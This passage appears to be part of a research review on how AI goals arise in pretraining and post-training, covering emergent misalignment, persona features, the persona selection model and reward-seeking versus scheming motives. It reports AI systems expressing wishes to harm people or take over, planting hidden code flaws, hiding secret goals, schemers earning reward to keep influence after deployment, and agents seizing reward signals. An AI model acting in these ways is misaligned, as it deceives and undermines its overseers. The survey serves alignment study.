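This bound doesn't depend on the trusted people's behaviour, so it holds even if they would never act this way. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complicated, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. The bound also covers every utility function, and reversing $U$ adds little more than a minus sign to its description. So an ideal compressor needs only a few bits of change to pursue any simple goal.

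To test whether this matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with RL, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. They found that the base model gave non-negligible probability to simple behaviours in unfamiliar situations, and that the RL agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but developers can't yet build one at scale.

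### Short programs for existing skills

Researchers have also measured how much information it takes to adapt real models. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that later training mostly brings it out. They defined a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can use a model's weights without counting them toward its length, that length measures how much information must be added to the model to reach the score.

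This length is uncomputable, like Kolmogorov complexity, so the team built short programs containing either a prompt, training examples, or a small set of extra weights. They encoded the prompts and examples with the arithmetic coding described earlier, using the language model itself as the compressor.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without an added program. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs generally used prompts. If this one did, the prompt took up about 650 bits, because the script for running it takes 3,704. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, a 3,992-bit program raised a standard score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

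Getting the best possible performance from a pretrained model took a much larger program. Olmo3-7B needed about 600 kilobytes for the word problems and 3 megabytes for a test of following instructions. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving on the word problems until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, the size of a complete new set of weights. After ordinary post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated that strong performance needed a program of less than a kilobyte.

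That drop doesn't mean that post-training added less than a kilobyte. The developers of these models used 150 to 180 gigabytes of post-training data, which included training examples for both tests. Post-training moved information from the program into the weights, where the measure no longer counts it. The lengths are also only upper bounds, and they leave out the software libraries. The 4,358-bit program is better evidence that a little information can make a large difference to what a model does, because it worked on a model that had not yet been post-trained.

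In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the trained part of a model as small as they could. They started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to it. The adapter's rank is the width of these matrices. At rank one, each is a single list of numbers, so adapting a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. For a whole model with 8 billion parameters, rank-one adapters still contain about 3 million numbers.

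Their method goes much further, training only a few numbers for the whole network. These numbers control how fixed random matrices mix the main directions in which each matrix already acts. Training 13 of them (26 bytes) with RL brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of about 8 billion parameters, to 91% on GSM8K. Training 120 brought it to 95%.

The model's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, and it was already good at these problems. Morris and colleagues give its starting score as 76% in one comparison and 88% in another, so the gain was either 15 points or about 4. The effect of the small update is clearer on harder tests. When they trained the model on more difficult problems, changing 13 numbers raised its average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and changing all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

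With 13 numbers, learning from worked solutions was much less effective, reaching 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from examples has to absorb every detail of the text, even irrelevant ones, while a reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Their GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Reversing every reward would supply the same amount of information. The researchers didn't try this, so we don't know whether 13 numbers would be enough to teach the model to avoid correct answers.

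They also suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. An experiment with known pretraining data supports the idea that RL often selects among habits the model already has. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues pretrained small models on a mix of datasets whose solutions had recognizable formats, then rewarded correct answers. The models quickly settled on one format.

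The format that became dominant was usually the most accurate one, but not always. In one run, a model that wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another switched almost entirely to the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the first became dominant instead, even though the second was still more accurate at the start, and the model's final score was lower. At the optimum of the KL formula with a low $\beta$, the model would keep using both formats, in proportion to how often the base model had reached correct answers with each. The formula describes what the reward favours, but a real training run can end somewhere else. With a stronger KL penalty, some solutions in a less favoured format did remain.

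### Small changes to dispositions

The results on task complexity and on 13 parameters are about skills. In both cases success meant doing well on a test, and a model that solves more word problems hasn't acquired a new aim. The evidence about dispositions comes from fine-tuning on harmful examples. When those examples come from one narrow field, the model can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect is known as emergent misalignment, and some researchers trace it to personas learned in pretraining.

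In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced this effect with a single rank-one adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model. They trained the adapter on risky financial advice, which sharply raised the share of harmful answers the model gave to eight harmless questions, each asked many times. Such an adapter takes up kilobytes instead of bytes but is still a tiny part of the model.

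At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo the change and protect the model against further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and harmful training worked again. So a small update can change a disposition, but how long the change lasts may depend on incidental features of the data.

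A smaller adapter can even produce broader harm than a larger one. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws. With a rank-1 adapter, 10.4% of the model's answers to questions unrelated to code were harmful. This fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64, and about 0.3% when they trained all the weights. The model's tendency to write insecure code rose unevenly as the adapters grew.

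Their explanation is itself a kind of compression argument. They argue that a small update, unlike a large one, has no room for a separate mechanism that writes insecure code. The simplest way for it to fit the examples is to strengthen a misaligned persona that the model already contains, which also produces other harmful behaviour. They support this with a probe that detected the persona's direction in the base model's internal activity, before any post-training.

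If this is right, a tight limit on bits does affect what disposition a model acquires, because it forces training to reuse something broad. But the data still determines what training reuses, since adapters trained on secure code produced almost no harmful answers. The pattern is also far from general, since the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions showed no peak at low rank. And when Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on openly bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were still harmful.

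*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a more direct sign that the harmful disposition was already there. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one internal feature (a pattern of activity that researchers had labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona") made 62% of answers harmful, while fine-tuning on harmful data had never produced more than 35%. If there were 65,536 features, naming this one would take 16 bits, and setting its strength would take a few more. This resembles Carlsmith's estimate that a short label could turn a concept the network already has into a goal. Naming a different feature would also take 16 bits, but most of those tested did not make the models harmful.

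The internal change that makes a model harmful can differ with the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote training data in a different format while keeping its content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code, and the harmful effect fell by 52.5% on average. In one model family, the directions associated with harm after training on medical and on financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. For medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04, so those two directions were unrelated. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, it gave more harmful answers. The number of bits needed to reach a disposition therefore depends on the model, the data and the training route.

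These experiments show changes in how models tend to answer, but they don't establish that the models choose their answers to cause harm, which they would have to do for harm to be their goal.

### Drift back towards pretraining

If a small update can change a disposition, another small update may be able to change it back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use compression to explain why the effects of post-training are fragile. They treat a model as a compressor that shares its limited capacity among a very large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and some new data. Training on the new data makes the model compress the two older datasets less well, and their theorem states that the loss of compression for each is inversely proportional to the dataset's size.

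They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both and the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness. SmolLM3's developers used about 32 terabytes of pretraining data and 150 gigabytes of post-training data, a ratio of about 213. According to the theorem, a little further training would worsen the compression of the post-training data about 213 times as much as that of the pretraining data.

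Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. Training a later version on an earlier version's outputs gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's outputs. This was true in every comparison, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training deteriorated faster at first, then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

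The theory predicts that a disposition installed by a small amount of post-training will be easy to lose, and easier still as pretraining scales up. This applies to good and bad dispositions alike, so harmful fine-tuning should also be fragile. The "resistance" in the title can come from unequal amounts of pretraining and post-training data alone, without the model wanting to keep its old goals.

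The argument has gaps. The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. The unsafe examples also taught the models to be unsafe, so some of the deterioration may not be a return to pretraining. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the effect across a model's whole development.

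Even if a model drifts back, the theory does not predict what it will then do, because a base model can portray characters with many different goals. Drake and Eberstadt tested whether such drift could explain the harm they had found. All four of their fine-tuned assistants moved back towards the base model by nearly the same amount, whether they had learned secure or insecure code and whether the training changed a small adapter or all the weights. Only the model with an adapter trained on insecure code also moved towards the misaligned persona, and it was the only one that became broadly harmful.

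### Why the numbers are so small

These counts of bits and bytes all leave out the pretrained model itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried their methods on Olmo3-7B with random weights and never got more than 1.1% of the word problems right. With the pretrained weights, the best score was 67.6%. Morris and colleagues likewise found that very small updates helped only the larger models. A short program or a tiny adapter works by selecting something the model already learned in pretraining.

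The same should hold for goals. "Reduce the company's carbon emissions" is a short instruction for a model that has learned about companies, carbon and emissions. For a model trained only on texts from before 1750, an adequate specification would have to explain a good deal of chemistry. A goal takes few bits to specify only when the model already has the concepts it uses. A model that compresses a wide range of text well has many such concepts, so many goals take few bits to specify, and replacing "reduce" with "increase" takes almost no extra bits.

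## 2025 and 2026: goals drawn from characters learned in pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model concepts, but also characters it can portray, such as nurses, fraudsters, film villains and fictional robots. If post-training makes an assistant by selecting and adjusting one of these characters, then pretraining influences the assistant's goals, because it supplies the characters to choose from. This is the strongest argument for a link between pretraining and goals, and much of the evidence for it comes from experiments that taught a model one narrow bad habit.

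### Insecure code and general malice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer containing an unrequested security flaw. The model then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Drake and Eberstadt later studied it with adapters of different sizes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, didn't produce it.

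*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports training four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another model graded the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent and harmful. After training on good answers from the same fields, no model gave more than one such answer in 240 (0.42%).

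Training on the same insecure code doesn't have this effect if the user's request asks for insecure code. Developers can use this as a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which they keep the bad answers in the training data but rewrite the requests to ask for them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare this with raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. On their account, training on an answer makes the assistant more like a character who would give that answer to that request.

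Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the assistant is well-meaning and 1% that it is malicious. A malicious assistant plants an unrequested flaw in half of its answers, and a well-meaning one leaves such a flaw by mistake in 5%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so three of them raise the probability of malice from 1% to 91%. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the probability stays at 1%.

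This explanation is easier to give afterwards than to use for prediction. Much of the insecure code on the internet comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. If the model also starts with a 10% probability that the assistant is careless, and careless programmers leave flaws as often as malicious ones plant them, then no number of examples can raise the probability of malice much above 9%. Nobody has measured these starting probabilities, so the explanation could also have fit a much weaker effect. It does predict the direction of the change, and it predicts that the change should not happen when the user asks for the flaw.

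### Characters inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, strengthened each in turn, and kept the ten that most influenced harmful behaviour.

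The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Wang and colleagues made the ordinary GPT-4o give harmful answers by strengthening this "toxic persona" feature, and suppressed the harm in the misaligned versions by weakening it. Several of the other nine represent sarcasm.

These findings fit Drake and Eberstadt's explanation for small adapters, which is that training strengthens a character the model already contains and so brings out that character's other habits too.

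Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers. A score carries far less information than a full written answer, so they infer that general malice is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of these models' written reasoning included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of harmful answers to 0.1% in a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code, but Rao and colleagues' results with another model suggest that such fast recovery can depend on incidental features of the data.

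*Data Attribution* ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the harmful features, to find out what kind of text those features come from. Many of the high-ranking documents were about fictional villains or domination, and others were sarcastic writing on many subjects. Training on these documents, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, produced at most 4.6% harmful answers, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate rose to 10.4% with little incoherence, compared with 4.0% for material based on random documents. One interpretation is that the model already contains the villain character, and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role.

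Other researchers have studied traits one at a time. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers need only a description of the trait to extract its vector, which they compute as the difference in average activity between two groups of responses. They can then add the vector to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in pretraining still work on the finished assistant, as we would expect if post-training adjusts existing traits.

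The assistant character also seems to draw on characters learned in pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and compared the average internal activity for each role. The roles differed most along a single direction, with ghosts, bards and hermits towards one end and consultants and reviewers towards the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end. The researchers then shifted the internal activity of two base models, which had no training as assistants, towards that end. This made the models more likely to complete "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant.

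Post-training holds the assistant in this position only loosely. In long conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI, all three models drifted away from the assistant's end, and models that had drifted were more likely to comply with harmful requests. However, distance from the assistant doesn't determine what a character wants. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

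Changing the character a model plays can also change its apparent preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B descriptions of 15 characters, without changing its weights, and fitted a separate set of utilities over 500 tasks for each character and for the default assistant.

### Changing what the text says about AI

If assistants draw on characters from pretraining, then changing how the text portrays AI should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary text and another on the same text without the documents that a filter had flagged as discussing AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots, in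 which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI behaves well in one set of these documents and badly in the other.

They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned option.

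| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios the added documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. They made no difference in those scenarios, and in the ones the documents did cover, 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% expected from a model guessing at random.

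All four versions then went through the same post-training. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the version with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version with ordinary text. Surprisingly, the version with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to steer a model away from that behaviour.

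These models are small, the test consists of single multiple-choice questions, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. The good examples also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment.

It is less clear when in pretraining such text has to appear. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it near the end. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that some effects require an earlier start. They wrote a list of values and had a language model add short first-person reflections based on the list to about 10% of the pretraining documents. They included the same reflections throughout pretraining for one model with 3 billion parameters, and only at the end for another.

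In moral dilemmas unlike those the reflections had targeted, the first model gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice and chose the risky option less often. The second put learning and creativity first, as did models that had seen no reflections. But the late reflections were enough to make the second model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safety training. The benefits of the reflections shrank if post-training didn't attach the assistant to the character who had written them.

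### What the text says and how well a model compresses it

These experiments changed the descriptions of agents in the training text, or when a model learns from them, which is separate from how well the model compresses the text. For example, two collections of stories could both show someone telling an AI system to shut down, with the AI complying 90% of the time in the first and refusing 90% of the time in the second. A perfect predictor needs 0.47 bits on average to encode the AI's decision in either collection, but it will portray a mostly obedient AI if trained on the first and a mostly defiant one if trained on the second.

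Now suppose both models start less accurate and give the common outcome a probability of only 80%. Their average code length is 0.52 bits. As training lowers it to 0.47, the first model's AI becomes more obedient and the second's more defiant. Better compression makes each model match its own text more closely, so we can't tell which way its behaviour will move without knowing what that text contains.

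The studies of pretraining support this separation. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' ordinary and filtered models averaged 49% and 48% on seven tests of ability, while their base models differed much more in how often they made misaligned choices. Minder and colleagues trained their early and late models to predict the same tokens in a different order, and the two ended up with different priorities. We also can't tell from the loss which of the characters in the training text the assistant will take on in post-training.

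### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues combine much of this evidence in an account they call the persona selection model. It builds on the earlier simulator account, in which a base model can portray many characters. They add that post-training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, whose traits and aims explain most of what users see. They consider it reasonable to attribute goals to the Assistant, much as readers do with a character in a novel, even if it is doubtful whether the network itself has any.

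Some odd behaviour fits this account well. When Marks and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning by stating that it had to hide its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, which is a standard example in stories and essays about dangerous AI. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

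Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is any agency besides the Assistant's. The possibilities range from the operating-system view to the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien monster. In the operating-system view, the network runs the character much as a computer runs a program and has no goals of its own. In the shoggoth view, the network does have its own goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves them. If the shoggoth view is right, we can't predict what the whole system will do by studying the Assistant, because the network could drop the role in an unfamiliar situation.

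Between these extremes, post-training might give the network a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a base model can portray one person who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a liar, or it could switch to the second person whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole misleads its users, although neither character lies.

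A second human-like character might also be playing the Assistant and distorting the part for its own purposes. Or the network might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, without the Assistant having planned it.

Marks and colleagues give a simplicity argument for expecting most of the agency to belong to the Assistant. A pretrained network can already portray agents with many different aims, so adapting one of them should be an easier way to fit the post-training data than building a new kind of agent from nothing. They compare this with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Like the maze argument of 2019, this is a reason to expect a certain kind of mechanism, in this case an adapted character, but it would apply to a cruel character too.

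Post-trained models also behave much like base models outside a conversation. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. This is evidence against the idea of a hidden agent that pursues the same goals everywhere, though they also found exceptions.

### A coin flip in the user's message

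In the most revealing exception, a user tells the assistant that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks it should do. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to work out how to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The user announces the flip, and the message ends just before the result.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In earlier tests, the dice problem had been among its most preferred tasks and the poisoning program among its least preferred. Marks and colleagues then paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones, and tested each pair with heads and tails assigned both ways, for a total of 50 prompts. Swapping the sides ensures that a general preference for the word "heads" can't explain the result. Claude consistently gave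 a much higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task. The base model it was trained from typically gave each outcome about 50%.

The missing word is in the user's message, which only reports how a coin landed. Nothing in the message suggests that the coin is biased, so a plain predictor should treat heads and tails as about equally likely. Claude's lean towards heads makes it a worse predictor. If we count only the two possible words, an even split needs 1 bit on average to encode a fair coin flip, whereas Claude's probabilities in the dice example need about 3.2 bits. The difference comes from a preference about what the assistant would have to do next, even though that has no effect on how the coin lands.

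This doesn't establish that the model writes "heads" to avoid the other task, as an agent would. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own. It may have learned to continue stories in which events tend to go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, including other people's words. All three are incompatible with the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which a post-trained model only predicts.

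Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The base models were split almost evenly. Most post-trained models favoured the harmless task, and larger ones generally favoured it more strongly. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless outcome an average probability of 83%. One small Gemma model slightly favoured the other task, and it is unclear why.

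Nguyen also traced when the preference appears, using OLMo 3.1, a model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The preference was absent after training on example conversations and appeared during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. A related OLMo model went through the same stages without acquiring the preference. Its pairs compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the first model's compared ways of responding in a chat. This suggests that the preference comes from what the training pairs reward.

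Safety training is evidence against the alternative explanation that post-training taught the models something about users. It contains many harmful requests, which should lead a model to expect more of them, yet the models favour the harmless task. Nguyen also tested adapters that other researchers had trained on bad advice. The training data contained ordinary user questions and no coin flips. Even so, the adapters for risky sports and risky finance changed the model's prediction of what a user would write by changing the assistant's character. They made Llama 3.1 8B favour the harmful task, reducing the probability of the harmless outcome to about 42%.

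The bias was also stronger for the harmful tasks that the assistant, when asked directly, most strongly preferred to avoid. This is good evidence that the two preferences are connected, but it doesn't settle whether a character is influencing an otherwise neutral predictor or post-training has given the predictor preferences of its own. Nguyen suggests training models to have other distinct characters and checking whether the bias changes with the character.

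Models can show a similar bias when they speak as the assistant. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models asked to choose at random among leisure activities for a user tended to choose the ones they had rated highly. A tool that flips a fair coin reduced the correlation between ratings and choices to 0.14. With a tool that only reports the time, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often looked up the time before deciding how to turn it into a choice.

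### Training beyond the available characters

Critics doubt that the persona account will hold under much heavier reinforcement learning (RL). *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that if RL only selected among human-like characters, a model's written reasoning should stay human-like. But with enough RL, the reasoning can become harder to read and less faithful to how the model reaches its answers. The essay concludes that strong RL favours whatever strategy earns reward, whether or not any character in the training text would use it.

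The evidence from unreadable reasoning is suggestive but not conclusive. Marks and colleagues note that a network might not treat its written reasoning as something the Assistant says or thinks. If so, the reasoning could become strange while the Assistant's aims stayed familiar.

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account but expects it to fail for superintelligent AI. A base model's training text contains no real examples of such a system. If developers use RL to make an assistant superintelligent, the network has to extrapolate how its character would behave with abilities that nobody in the text has had. The result might differ from what people would want on reflection, even if the original character was kind.

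Marks and colleagues share some of these doubts. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters to draw on. They expect that much more post-training could do the same in language models, especially if the models have to handle tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. But they didn't find that their account became less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. Each new generation of models also learns from text about earlier AI assistants, which gives it more examples of how such a character behaves.

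## 2025 and 2026: goals selected by reinforcement learning

In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained with heavy reinforcement learning (RL) won't necessarily want reward, even if the training favours whatever strategy earns it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) sums up his view: reward "chisels" a combination of context-dependent patterns of thought into a network.

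Suppose developers reward a robot for picking up litter. Whenever it picks some up, training strengthens the circuits that led to the action, such as one that moves the arm towards anything the camera classifies as litter. The robot can end up collecting litter reliably without representing reward. AIXI, by contrast, receives its reward as an input and tries to maximize it. A language model trained with reinforcement learning may never see its score, because the training program uses the score to adjust the weights from outside.

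A system could still come to aim at reward, but systems with quite different aims could also earn it. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an essay about toy models of training, imagines someone who wants to be healthier and trains a powerful agent with a reward based on their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent might seize control of the reward signal and set it as high as possible, force the person to exercise forever to maximize the measured quantities, or suggest helpful routines, as intended. While the agent is too weak to do anything drastic, it could earn high reward by suggesting routines, whichever of the three it would do with more power.

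### Motives that get themselves selected

Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI system's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the system that influence what it does. RL gives a pattern more influence when the actions it leads to earn high reward. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it represents as leading to some result, which can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening bracket. Mallen and Shlegeris offer this framework as a way to predict behaviour, and don't claim that a network has separate parts that correspond to motives and beliefs. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends the same vocabulary because it may fit the way training works more closely than the usual terms do.

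The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. At least three kinds of system would get the highest possible reward in this training.

A reward-seeker aims at the reward itself, or at something very close to it. A schemer wants something beyond training, such as a world full of paperclips, and earns reward so that it will still have influence after deployment (the deceptive alignment described in 2019). The third kind, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, has a mixture of narrower motives. It might want to pass any tests it is given and to please the grading model when there is one, with no overall aim connecting the two.

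These systems write the same code in training, so they earn the same reward. Their behavior can differ when circumstances change. If developers credibly promise a high reward for doing something harmful, for instance, a reward-seeker will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A schemer, which wants influence after deployment, will refuse in order to hide its motives. Once deployed, a schemer can be expected to seek power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A reward-seeker is more likely to keep responding to local incentives, which makes it somewhat easier to control. A kludge's behavior depends on which motives it contains.

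The motive developers intend may earn less reward than any of these. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that aims only to pass the correct ones will score lower than an agent that passes them all. Developers can fix the tests or change the instructions to ask for whatever the tests reward, as in inoculation prompting.

A gain in capability can also change which motives training favours, even if the reward stays the same. An agent might want a high number in the file where the developers log its rewards. As long as passing the tests is its best way to raise that number, training will strengthen this motive. If the agent becomes able to edit the file directly, doing so will raise the number but not the reward used in training, so training will no longer favour the motive.

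Mallen and Shlegeris later identified an important omission, which is that an AI system's own reflection on what it wants can affect its motives and might even be their main cause. They also expect motives to keep changing after deployment, once systems have better memory and more contact with one another, much as culture has changed what people want since humans evolved.

### What the starting point contributes

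Since several kinds of motive fit the same training, other influences must determine which one a system ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences implicit priors. Pretraining is the most important one for current language models. Many models probably finish RL without cheating in ways that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to a Bayesian update, in which a motive's final probability depends on both its starting probability and how much reward it brings. The formula for RL with a KL penalty has the same structure.

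Biologists have a standard equation for this kind of process, which George Price published in 1970. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to track traits that the reward doesn't target but that spread anyway. Let $z$ be 1 for an output that shows some trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $w$ be the weight that training gives the output. If the outputs themselves don't change as they are passed on, the average of $z$ changes in one round by

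$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where the bars mark averages and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with the trait tend to get more weight.

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a task include reasoning about what the grader will check. The model succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 50% of the others. Each round of training makes the new model imitate only the successes. The covariance is 0.00099 and the average weight is 0.501, so the share of attempts with this habit rises from 1% to about 1.2% after one round. If the success rates stayed the same, every round would multiply the odds of the habit by 1.2, and it would appear in 28% of attempts after 20 rounds and 99% after 50.

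A trait that never appears has a covariance of zero, so selection can't make it more common, however useful it would be. A trait that appears once in a million attempts would still appear in fewer than 1% of attempts after 50 rounds.

The base model's probabilities matter directly here, because habits with short codes have a head start in RL. A one-in-a-million habit takes about 20 bits to encode with the base model, and each round of selection in this example makes up 0.26 bits, so the habit needs about 76 rounds to reach even odds. But the calculation depends only on a habit's starting probability and success rates, so a habit of reasoning about what the user needs would have spread exactly as fast if those numbers were the same.

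Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also studies how a model's state just before heavy RL affects the outcome. Among other ideas, it illustrates a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

The earlier arguments about simplicity, counting and speed apply here too, and they conflict. Simplicity might favour reward-seekers and schemers over kludges, and counting might favour schemers, but speed should favour kludges most and schemers least. A schemer might also turn into a reward-seeker during a long training run, because it never uses the machinery that would make it behave differently from one. Nobody knows how strong any of these effects is in a real network, so much still has to be tested by experiment.

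### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

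Writing the grader's preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize a test. One model wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore used the ordinary next-token loss to train models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated a false claim as common knowledge. The documents described what various parties wanted but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so a model could not learn the behaviour by copying an example.

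Another problem in early trials was that a model might learn that its grader liked a certain coding style, conclude that users liked it too, and adopt the style for their sake. So the team always used two parties with opposing preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses single marks more often than the second, the grader has more influence than the leadership.

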